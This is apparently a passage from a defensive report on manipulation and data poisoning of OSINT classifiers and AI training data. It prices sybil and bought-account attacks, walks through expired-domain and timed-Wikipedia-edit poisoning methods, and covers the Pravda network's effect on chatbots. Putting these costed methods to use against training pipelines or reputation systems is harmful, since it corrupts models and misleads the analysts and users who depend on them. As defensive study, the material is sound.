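*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises a method that ignores endorsements and rewards accuracy. Resnick and Sami designed it for sites that recommend films, books or articles. People were already buying and selling votes on one such site, the news site Digg.

An OSINT version of their "influence limiter" would keep an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely a report is to be true. Accounts give their opinions one after another. An account with reputation *R* moves the estimate by a share β towards its own opinion, where β is *R* or 1, whichever is smaller:

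new estimate = (1 − β) × old estimate + β × opinion.

Once the truth is known, the account's reputation changes by

β × (squared error of the old estimate − squared error of the opinion).

Every account starts with a reputation of *c*/*n*. The operator chooses *n*, the number of fake accounts the system should withstand, and *c*, the total damage it can accept.

Squared error can't exceed 1, so an account can lose at most its whole reputation on a bad opinion. If the prediction moves only part of the way towards an opinion, the error rises by at most that fraction of what a full move would add. An account's net damage is therefore at most its starting reputation of *c*/*n*, and *n* fakes can do at most *c* in total. Resnick and Sami's guarantee holds whatever share of accounts is honest, under some mild technical conditions on the attack.

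For example, if *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 1, the damage done by turning one perfectly right estimate into a perfectly wrong one, a new account starts with a reputation of 0.001. If the estimate stands at 0.5 and the account correctly calls the report true, its reputation grows by a quarter (0.001 × 0.25). After 20 such reports the account's influence is still under 9 per cent, and it needs 31 to reach full influence. If the operator wants to withstand a million fakes, a new account needs 62.

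The system loses the good advice it ignores during those early reports. Resnick and Sami proved in 2007 that the total loss from each honest account, over everything it ever rates, is at most proportional to log(*n*/*c*). In 2008 they proved that no method with the same protection can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

Some fake accounts will earn good records by luck. Among 1,000 fakes that guess at random between true and false, about one will be right ten times in a row, and among a million, about one will be right twenty times in a row. A defender who expects more fakes therefore has to require a longer record before trusting any account. No record would be long enough against unlimited fakes, so a system could withstand them only by ignoring all its users, including the honest ones.

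The influence limiter also discourages copying trusted accounts, since repeating what one has just said doesn't improve the estimate and so earns no credit. Under Konstantinov and Lampert's weighting, an attacker could gain weight by copying accurate news. But even with the influence limiter, copying an unknown account can earn credit. If an honest newcomer moves the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.5005, the next account to agree earns almost as much credit as the newcomer did. An attacker could therefore have a thousand fake accounts repeat whatever promising newcomers report.

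A bigger weakness for OSINT is that the guarantee limits only net damage. An account can earn full influence with 31 correct reports about minor matters, then use it all to suppress one warning about the product the attacker cares about. The account loses its reputation, and the bound holds because the earlier help offsets the harm. A security team might still think the suppressed warning did far more harm than the 31 reports did good. Resnick and Sami also acknowledge that they count only the immediate effect of each opinion, not how it changes the way the system processes later ones.

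### When the answer comes late or never

The influence limiter can update a reputation only once somebody knows the truth. On a film site, this happens when the user watches the film and rates it. Tweets about software flaws appeared an average of eight days before the flaws were listed in the official database, which suggests that news of a flaw can go unconfirmed for longer.

An account with full influence could post ten lies in those eight days, and each would count in full because the account would not yet have lost influence for any of them. The damage could reach 10 instead of 1. The operator could set aside the influence behind each report until someone confirms or refutes it, which restores the limit but slows honest newcomers. If each report has to be settled before the next one can count, 31 reports at eight days each take 248 days.

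Some questions, such as which government was behind an attack, are never settled. If the system counts sources' opinions on these questions, an attacker can lie about them without losing reputation, as long as nobody exposes the lie. If it excludes those opinions, analysts lose the input of even its best sources on some of the questions they care about most. An operator might treat the analysts' consensus as the truth, but the attacker may already have influenced it.

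The reports that analysts check aren't a random sample either. Analysts probably check alarming claims about widely used products sooner than less alarming ones about obscure software, so an account that covers obscure products earns influence more slowly. Resnick and Sami left correcting for this selection to future work.

### Four ways to defeat a reputation, and what they cost

An attacker caught lying can discard the account and open another, which Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) call whitewashing. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards openly sell phone verifications for new accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks the price of these verifications, and *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced daily price data for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

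According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), verifying a fake account cost an average of $0.10 for X, $0.11 for TikTok, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The average by country was $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. The researchers attribute high prices like Japan's to the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo identification, so strict checks seem to make fake accounts more expensive. But an attacker can register a Facebook account in a country where verification is cheap and use it to post about a country where verification is expensive.

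Some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90 per cent with another. COTSI's *Methodology* gives a higher typical price, around 50 cents.

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, found that finished accounts sold for an average of 1.3 euro cents on X and 0.8 on Instagram. That is less than the average price of a phone check alone, perhaps because the sellers use the cheapest countries or verify some accounts by email.

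A more patient attacker builds up a good record with accurate, harmless posts before lying. A language model can write the posts, so the main obstacles are the time it takes and the risk that the platform removes the account first. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues set up accounts to publish posts and bought engagement for them. Two months after the experiment began, Bluesky had removed all four accounts on its platform, and X had removed two of the four on its own.

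Fake accounts can also endorse one another, or an attacker can buy endorsements for them from someone else's fakes. COTSI quotes an earlier NATO study in which €10 bought 10,000 likes or 200 comments. At those prices, an attacker could cheaply raise the votes and comments that Khurana and colleagues' Reddit score counts. Four weeks after Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought engagement in 2025, X still showed 43 per cent of what they had bought there, Instagram 84 per cent and Bluesky all of it. Removing fake accounts doesn't necessarily remove their endorsements; the Russian network VKontakte, for example, removed 96 per cent of the fake accounts, but 70 per cent of the engagement remained. An OSINT system that recorded the counts on the first day would still include engagement that was later removed.

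Finally, an attacker can take over an account that people already trust by hijacking it or paying its owner. Wright (2026) describes the trade in accounts in *سوق مفتوحة لبيع وشراء حسابات مواقع التواصل الاجتماعي!* ("An open market for buying and selling social media accounts"), a *Financial Times* article that the newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic. The Princeton researcher Alejandro Cuevas counted about 6,300 sales on one marketplace, DealBaron, between June and December 2025. The sales totalled $1.4 million, with an average price of $222 and a range of $5 to $19,000. Cuevas also estimated that about 40 per cent of the YouTube channels on sale at another marketplace had already changed their identity and content at least once.

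An Instagram account that explained the news with cartoons of a monkey, and had more than 390,000 followers, sold for $6,000. Within weeks the new owner was using it to promote digital products. An abrupt change like that is a useful warning sign, but a buyer who wanted to poison a classifier would avoid it by continuing to post the cartoons. Under every reputation rule described above, the new owner would inherit the old owner's record.

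Even accounts that have passed an identity check are for sale. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes one shop selling TikTok accounts that had passed China's real-name registration, and another selling "high trust" Google advertising accounts for £5 to €300.

### A budget for outnumbering 1,000 honest accounts

To outnumber 1,000 honest accounts, an attacker needs 1,001 fakes that last long enough to be useful. If the platform removes a share *r* of them first, the attacker has to buy

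1,001 / (1 − *r*).

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked the fake accounts that had delivered their purchases five weeks later. Combining the removal rates with their prices gives this:

| Platform | Price per account | Removed within five weeks | Accounts to buy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | €0.008 | 22% | 1,284 | €10 |
| X | €0.013 | 82% | 5,562 | €72 |
| TikTok | €0.072 | 4% | 1,043 | €75 |
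| Facebook | €0.086 | 39% | 1,641 | €141 |
| YouTube | €0.067 | 55% | 2,225 | €149 |
| Bluesky | €0.116 | 55% | 2,225 | €258 |
| VKontakte | €0.715 | 96% | 25,025 | €17,893 |

On six of the seven platforms, an attacker can buy enough fake accounts to outnumber a thousand people for less than €300. The average removal rate rose from 13 per cent in 2024 to 50 per cent in 2025, but halving the number of accounts that survive only doubles a very small cost. VKontakte is the exception because fake accounts there are expensive and the platform removes nearly all of them.

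These costs are rough. The removal rates come from accounts that had just sold likes and comments in bulk, which platforms have good reason to look for. Fake accounts that only post would probably last longer. Also, according to the report's summary, X removed about half the fake accounts, and at that rate the cost on X would be €26. But if each X account needed a new phone check at the Cambridge average price, 5,562 of them would cost about $556.

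Now suppose the operator ignores any account less than a year old. The attacker could buy new accounts on X and leave them idle for a year. How many would survive depends on how often X removes idle accounts, which none of these studies measured. The table shows some possibilities:

| Removed every five weeks | Left after a year | Accounts to buy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 1,707 | €22 |
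| 20% | 10% | 10,200 | €133 |
| 50% | 0.07% | 1.35 million | €17,600 |
| 82% | almost none | 56 billion | not feasible |

The age requirement could therefore be a serious obstacle, or it could just mean the attacker has to plan a year ahead. I expect idle accounts to face a figure nearer the top of the table, since they do little that would expose them.

An attacker in a hurry could buy old accounts instead. 1,001 of them would cost about $222,000 at DealBaron's average price of $222, or about $5,000 at its lowest price of $5. Much of the average price is for an account's audience, so accounts that are merely old should cost much less than $222. But 1,001 accounts is about a sixth of everything DealBaron sold in those seven months, so buying that many might push up the price or attract attention.

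The age requirement also costs the defender a year of posts from every honest newcomer.

These budgets apply to systems that collect posts by keyword from anyone. Against a system like SYNAPSE, the attacker would do better to buy a few accounts that the analysts already follow or might add. Seven accounts, enough to tie the 17 to 3 vote, would cost about $1,600 at DealBaron's average price, though accounts that security analysts respect may rarely come up for sale.

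An operator of the influence limiter can use prices like these to set *n*. On X, each fake that survives five weeks costs about 7 euro cents, so €10,000 buys roughly 138,000 of them. With *c* still at 1, an honest newcomer would need 54 correct reports to reach full influence, compared with 31 when the operator expects 1,000 fakes. Each tenfold increase in the attacker's budget adds about ten more reports.

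## Source lists and reputation systems in real use

Fake accounts cost so little that many operators don't try to rate the public. They collect only from a list of chosen accounts and sites, so a thousand fake accounts outside the list contribute nothing. In practice, such lists keep out unknown sources but still admit falsehoods published under a trusted name. In most recorded cases, the false items reached readers, search tools or shared datasets, but whether they also changed a trained model is usually unknown or disputed.

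### The case for a list

According to Shafee and colleagues, threat-intelligence systems collect data either by keyword or from trusted sources, and operators choose the second approach to reduce false alarms. A list of trusted sources is also easy to run and audit. When a false item gets in, the operator can see which account supplied it and who added that account to the list. The list also has no reputation score that an attacker could raise with bought votes or a long account history.

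Dionísio and colleagues followed chosen accounts because they expected less noise than from searching all of Twitter, though they didn't compare the two approaches. To test the effect of adding accounts, they trained their classifier on tweets from one set of accounts, then tested it on a later month's tweets from that set and a second one. For two of the three organisations they worked with, the classifier found at least as large a share of the relevant tweets as before. For the third, the share fell from 94 to 85 per cent, but the added accounts may not be the reason, because the tweets were also newer.

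### What waiting for the official entry costs

The strictest list would contain only official sources, such as the US National Vulnerability Database. Dionísio and colleagues reported that tweets in their collection appeared between 1 and 148 days before the database entry, and later papers, including the one by Shafee and colleagues, repeat the larger number. The examples that Dionísio and colleagues published don't match it:

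| Product | First tweet shown | Database entry | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Flash Player | 14 February 2017 | 15 February 2017 | 1 |
| Broadcom chip | 24 March 2017 | 27 March 2017 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 31 January 2017 | 6 February 2017 | 6 |
| Microsoft Windows | 6 February 2017 | 16 March 2017 | 38 |
| Apache Tomcat | 29 January 2017 | 20 March 2017 | 50 |
| VMware Player | 27 March 2017 | 8 June 2017 | 73 |
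| Mozilla Firefox | 8 March 2017 | 11 June 2018 | 460 |
| Red Hat CloudForms | 1 March 2017 | 27 July 2018 | 513 |

None of these gaps is 148 days. The famous figure probably comes from overlooking the change of year in the Red Hat example, since 1 March to 27 July is 148 days within a single year. If the dates in the table are right, the longest lead was 513 days.

Neither number is a good guide to the usual delay. *Analyzing the Perceived Severity of Cybersecurity Threats Reported on Social Media* (2019) cites a median of seven days between the first online report of a flaw and its database entry, which is consistent with the eight-day average that Alves and colleagues measured.

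Dionísio and colleagues were themselves using a source list, and their chosen accounts supplied every tweet in the table, so these delays also don't measure what an operator loses by using one. Most of the tweets quoted a CVE number, the standard identifier for a software flaw, and the researchers found no tweet in their data that announced a flaw without such a number or something similar. Alves and colleagues found something similar. Six of their ten representative groups of tweets preceded the database entry, and in all six cases a patch was already available, so somebody official knew about the flaw and the database was slow to list it. An operator who followed the software makers as well as the database would probably have avoided much of the delay.

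A source list can miss important news from accounts that are not on it. Dionísio and colleagues report that on 24 August 2018 a Twitter user published a previously unknown Windows flaw, along with code to exploit it, 16 days before the official announcement. The classifier correctly marked the tweet as relevant, but only after the researchers had fed it in themselves.

The value of such posts depends on their use. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) tried to predict which published flaws attackers would exploit, and found that tweets gave no improvement over the database's descriptions. Waiting for enough people to tweet also delayed the prediction. An operator with that goal could exclude Twitter with little loss.

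### The database in 2026

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) now lists new flaws quickly but often with few details. Poireault (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that the NVD takes in published CVE records within about an hour. The delays now arise when analysts at NIST, which runs the database, add severity scores and lists of affected products.

Submissions to the National Vulnerability Database rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). NIST's analysts completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective* reports a backlog of 13,000 flaws in February 2024 and more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. At the 2025 pace, clearing that backlog would take almost eight months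 even if no new flaws arrived. Department of Commerce OIG's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) concluded that NIST's management had not been enough to clear the backlog or keep pace with submissions.

Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritised only flaws that meet certain criteria, such as those in critical software. It still lists the others but doesn't schedule them for analysis, and it now treats most of the old backlog the same way. The number of flaws keeps growing, and passed 100,000 for the year by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026).

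An operator can therefore use the database to check whether a CVE number exists, but can less often use it to check a post's claims about the flaw. A missing number is weak evidence that a post is fake, since several of the genuine tweets from 2017 quoted numbers that the database had not yet listed. The details in a record increasingly depend on whoever submitted it. NIST no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one.

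NIST is also building an AI tool to help add the missing details, as described in *Shaping the NVD for the Future*. This could restore much of what analysts have lost, but anyone who uses the database as a trusted set would then need to know which entries a person had checked.

Repeating the 2017 comparison on current data would take some care. MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, has acknowledged inaccurate publication times in 87 per cent of its recent records (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). A wrong timestamp could create or hide a lead of only a day or two.

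### Ratings of news sites

An operator who collects news as well as security posts can buy or reuse an existing list of news sites rated for reliability. Several organisations produce such ratings, and they mostly agree. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High Level of Correspondence Across Different News Domain Quality Rating Sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings and found generally high correlations. They combined the ratings into a single set covering 11,520 sites, using statistical estimates where a rater had not scored a site.

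Agreement among raters suggests that the choice of rater matters less than one might fear, though the raters could still be wrong, since they may apply similar standards and miss the same problems. Coverage is the bigger problem for OSINT. Even 11,520 sites are a tiny part of the web, and the ratings concern news publishers, whereas early reports of software flaws often come from personal blogs, code repositories and individual accounts. An operator who excludes all unrated sources loses most of these, but admitting them all also lets in any site that an attacker has just set up.

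A site's rating also applies to everything it publishes. A reliable newspaper can still repeat a criminal's invented data breach in good faith.

### When the trusted source is the problem

In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's real account to post a false report of bombs at the White House. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. The Associated Press is one of the most trusted news agencies in the world, so any list of reliable sources would have included its account, and any reputation score would have rated it near the top.

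The agency disowned the post within minutes, and the market recovered. The correction would have come too late to stop an automatic alert, but early enough to protect a classifier that retrains once a week. Because alerts lose value by the hour and training examples keep nearly all of theirs for a week, an operator could send out alerts at once and hold the same posts back from training until corrections have had time to appear. The delay would do little against false posts that nobody notices.

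A case involving malware files was closer to an attack on training data. VirusTotal is a site where anyone can submit a suspicious file for dozens of antivirus programs to scan, and security companies use its collection. According to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family in 2020. Somebody had used a program that automatically rewrites a file's code to make many variants of the ransomware, and had submitted them to a file-sharing platform within a short time. The variants' code was 74 to 98 per cent similar, and all of them had the same compilation time. Antivirus programs assigned the variants to the family even though some of them would not run.

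The files entered a collection that others learn from, and ATLAS classes the incident as poisoning. But its account doesn't identify a model that trained on them and got worse, or explain what the submitter wanted. The variants' identical compilation times exposed them as a group, which shows why metadata is worth keeping, although an attacker who expected a check could have changed the times.

### Buying expired sites

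A trusted site can also change hands without anyone breaking in. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied large image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. People training a model download the pictures themselves, often years after the dataset's makers looked at them. In the meantime, some of the domain names expire, and anyone can buy one and serve a different picture at the old address.

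An attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a dataset of 408 million images, for $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images, at roughly 0.15 cents each. Collecting the images for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day the dataset was released, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired sites that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domain names for each one and recorded the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They returned an error message instead of a picture, so they poisoned nobody's data.

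In a test on a private copy of LAION-400M, researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the total. A model trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60 per cent of trials. The attacker could change the images but not the captions, which is similar to the position of an OSINT attacker who controls content but not labels.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this. They searched two datasets for sites that had changed both owner and pictures, and found only one, which its new owner was using to show adverts. That is reassuring about those two datasets up to 2022, but this kind of search could miss an attacker who broke into a site without buying it.

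The fix is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. The dataset's makers publish a hash for each image, and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match. The makers of six datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added a checking option to the most popular download program. Three other datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes.

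Hashes only help if someone checks them, and although two older face datasets had included hashes for years, nearly all the programs people used to download the images didn't check them. Checking also discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched exactly. Honest site owners had presumably resized or re-encoded most of the other 1.8 million, and a strict check would discard them all.

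OSINT operators are exposed to this attack if they save only links to labelled posts and fetch the pages again for retraining. They are also exposed if they keep collecting new articles from a list of trusted blogs without checking whether the sites have changed owners. Saving the text of each post when an analyst labels it prevents the attack, because later retraining uses the saved copy.

### Editing Wikipedia at the right moment

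The second attack that Carlini and colleagues describe requires an attacker to control a page for only a few minutes. Many language models learn from copies of Wikipedia that its operators publish on a schedule. At the time of the study, the operators started copying the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order. The researchers could use earlier copies to predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could insert a falsehood shortly before then, and it would stay in the copy permanently even if a volunteer removed it from the article soon afterwards.

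About 32 per cent of the removals the researchers studied took more than an hour. Combining this with the timing errors, they estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles. Estimates for the other languages studied ranged from about 1 to 25 per cent, with a median of 8.2. Wikipedia would block anyone who tried this on thousands of articles, so the figures are better read as the chance that one well-timed edit succeeds. The researchers made no edits and didn't train a model on altered copies.

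The researchers suggested that Wikimedia copy articles in random order, or hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Extending the window for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50 to 90 per cent. Wikimedia acknowledged the problem when the researchers reported it, but they don't say that it adopted either change. Neither change would stop a subtle falsehood in an article that few people watch.

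### The Pravda network

The Pravda network may be the largest attempt so far to influence language models through public text, although its operators' aims are uncertain. It consists of about 150 sites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that they published 3.6 million articles a year. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers suspected that they were meant for the programs that collect text for AI.

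NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025. It chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to every chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone trying to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33 per cent of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48 per cent and gave no useful answer in the rest.

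Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found a much lower figure. Only 5 per cent of the answers they collected from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, often to warn that a claim was disputed. Most of these references came in answers to questions about topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered. They concluded that the chatbots cited the network because few other sources were available.

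The two studies' results differ less than their headline figures do. NewsGuard tested claims the network was known to have spread, and two of its three types of prompt pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. It found links to Pravda articles in 56 of the 450 answers, or about 12 per cent, which isn't far from the other study's 8 per cent. Many of the other false answers could have come from other outlets, which carried some of the same claims. To isolate the network's effect, NewsGuard would have needed to test similar falsehoods that the network had not published.

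A link to a Pravda article shows that the chatbot found it in a web search. Neither study shows that the articles changed a model during training. They might have, since a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. But a backdoor relies on a trigger that appears nowhere else in the training data. A false claim about the war in Ukraine is different because the training data also contains other material on the subject, which could weaken the claim's effect.

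If missing coverage is the main cause, the risk in OSINT is greatest for obscure products, which have the fewest honest sources. Blocking the known Pravda sites is easy and worth doing, but new domain names cost little, and the network's articles can also arrive through respectable sites. In 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found nearly 2,000 links to the network on Wikipedia.

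### Community Notes

X runs Community Notes, one of the largest reputation systems in use. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. X shows a note publicly once its ratings meet X's standard. X also uses the ratings to continually retrain the model that makes this decision, so manipulated ratings would poison its training data directly, unlike in the cases above.

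To join, a volunteer needs an account at least six months old, with a verified phone number and no recent rule violations. New volunteers can only rate notes, and they need five points before they can write them. They gain points when their ratings match a note's final status and lose points when they don't. X also calculates how often each rater has agreed with final outcomes, then recalculates the results without those who agreed less than about two-thirds of the time.

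The main protection comes from how the model counts ratings. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain that it predicts each rating as

overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The Community Notes algorithm infers viewpoints from the pattern of ratings alone. If people who usually disagree both like a note, a shared viewpoint can't explain their ratings, so the algorithm gives the note a higher helpfulness score. A note needs a score of about 0.4 to appear.

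Suppose 40 raters belong to one camp and 10 to the other. Everyone in the larger camp approves of note A, and no one in the smaller camp does. In the larger camp, 30 raters approve of note B, as do 7 in the smaller camp. A simple vote favours A by 80 per cent to 74. If raters are equally generous, the model in effect takes the midpoint between the two camps' approval rates, which is 50 per cent for A and 72.5 per cent for B, so B wins. Adding hundreds more supporters of A from the larger camp would not change this result.

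But an attacker can join the smaller camp. Ten fake accounts could rate old notes the way its members do and then approve A. A's approval in that camp would rise to 10 out of 20, which would raise the midpoint to 75 per cent and put A ahead of B. The method makes crude vote-stuffing useless, but it gives extra influence to anyone who convincingly imitates a minority. X publishes the code and the ratings, which helps researchers check the system but also lets attackers practise on it.

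*Wired* reported in 2023 that Community Notes contributors were concerned about groups coordinating their ratings. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated such an attack and found that if 5 to 20 per cent of raters were dishonest, they could suppress helpful notes of their choice. The simulation shows that such an attack can work but doesn't measure how often one happens. Suppressing a note is also easier than getting one published, since most notes never reach the threshold.

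Community Notes would transfer only partly to threat intelligence. Its protection relies on lasting disagreements among raters that the model can learn. Security researchers don't split into two camps over whether a router has a flaw, and a report about an obscure product might never attract enough ratings. The rule that rewards agreement with final outcomes has the same weakness as the influence limiter, because an account can build its reputation on easy cases and then use it to influence an important one.

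### What official guidance asks for

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and its partners in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, which recommends that organisations use reliable sources, record provenance, verify data with hashes and digital signatures, and screen training data for anomalies. It covers both attacks that Carlini and colleagues described. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI also recommends checking downloaded data, as well as data sanitisation and training methods that resist poisoning.

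Of these measures, hashes have the strongest evidence behind them, because a matching hash reliably shows that nobody has changed a file since its maker calculated the hash. They work well for a fixed dataset but hardly at all for a live feed, where posts have no earlier version to match.

Provenance records make it easier to remove a dishonest account's posts, but nobody seems to have measured how much faster an OSINT team recovers from poisoning when it keeps these records.

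The agencies' advice to screen for anomalies is weaker than it sounds, because the attacks by Koh and colleagues easily got past such filters. The agencies also suggest combining several models, but models trained on the same poisoned posts may all make the same error.

The instruction to use reliable sources is sensible, but the operator must still decide which sources are reliable and how often to recheck them. Digital signatures don't solve this problem, because they prove who published an item but not whether it is true. If the Associated Press had signed its posts automatically in 2013, the false report about the White House would probably have carried a valid signature.
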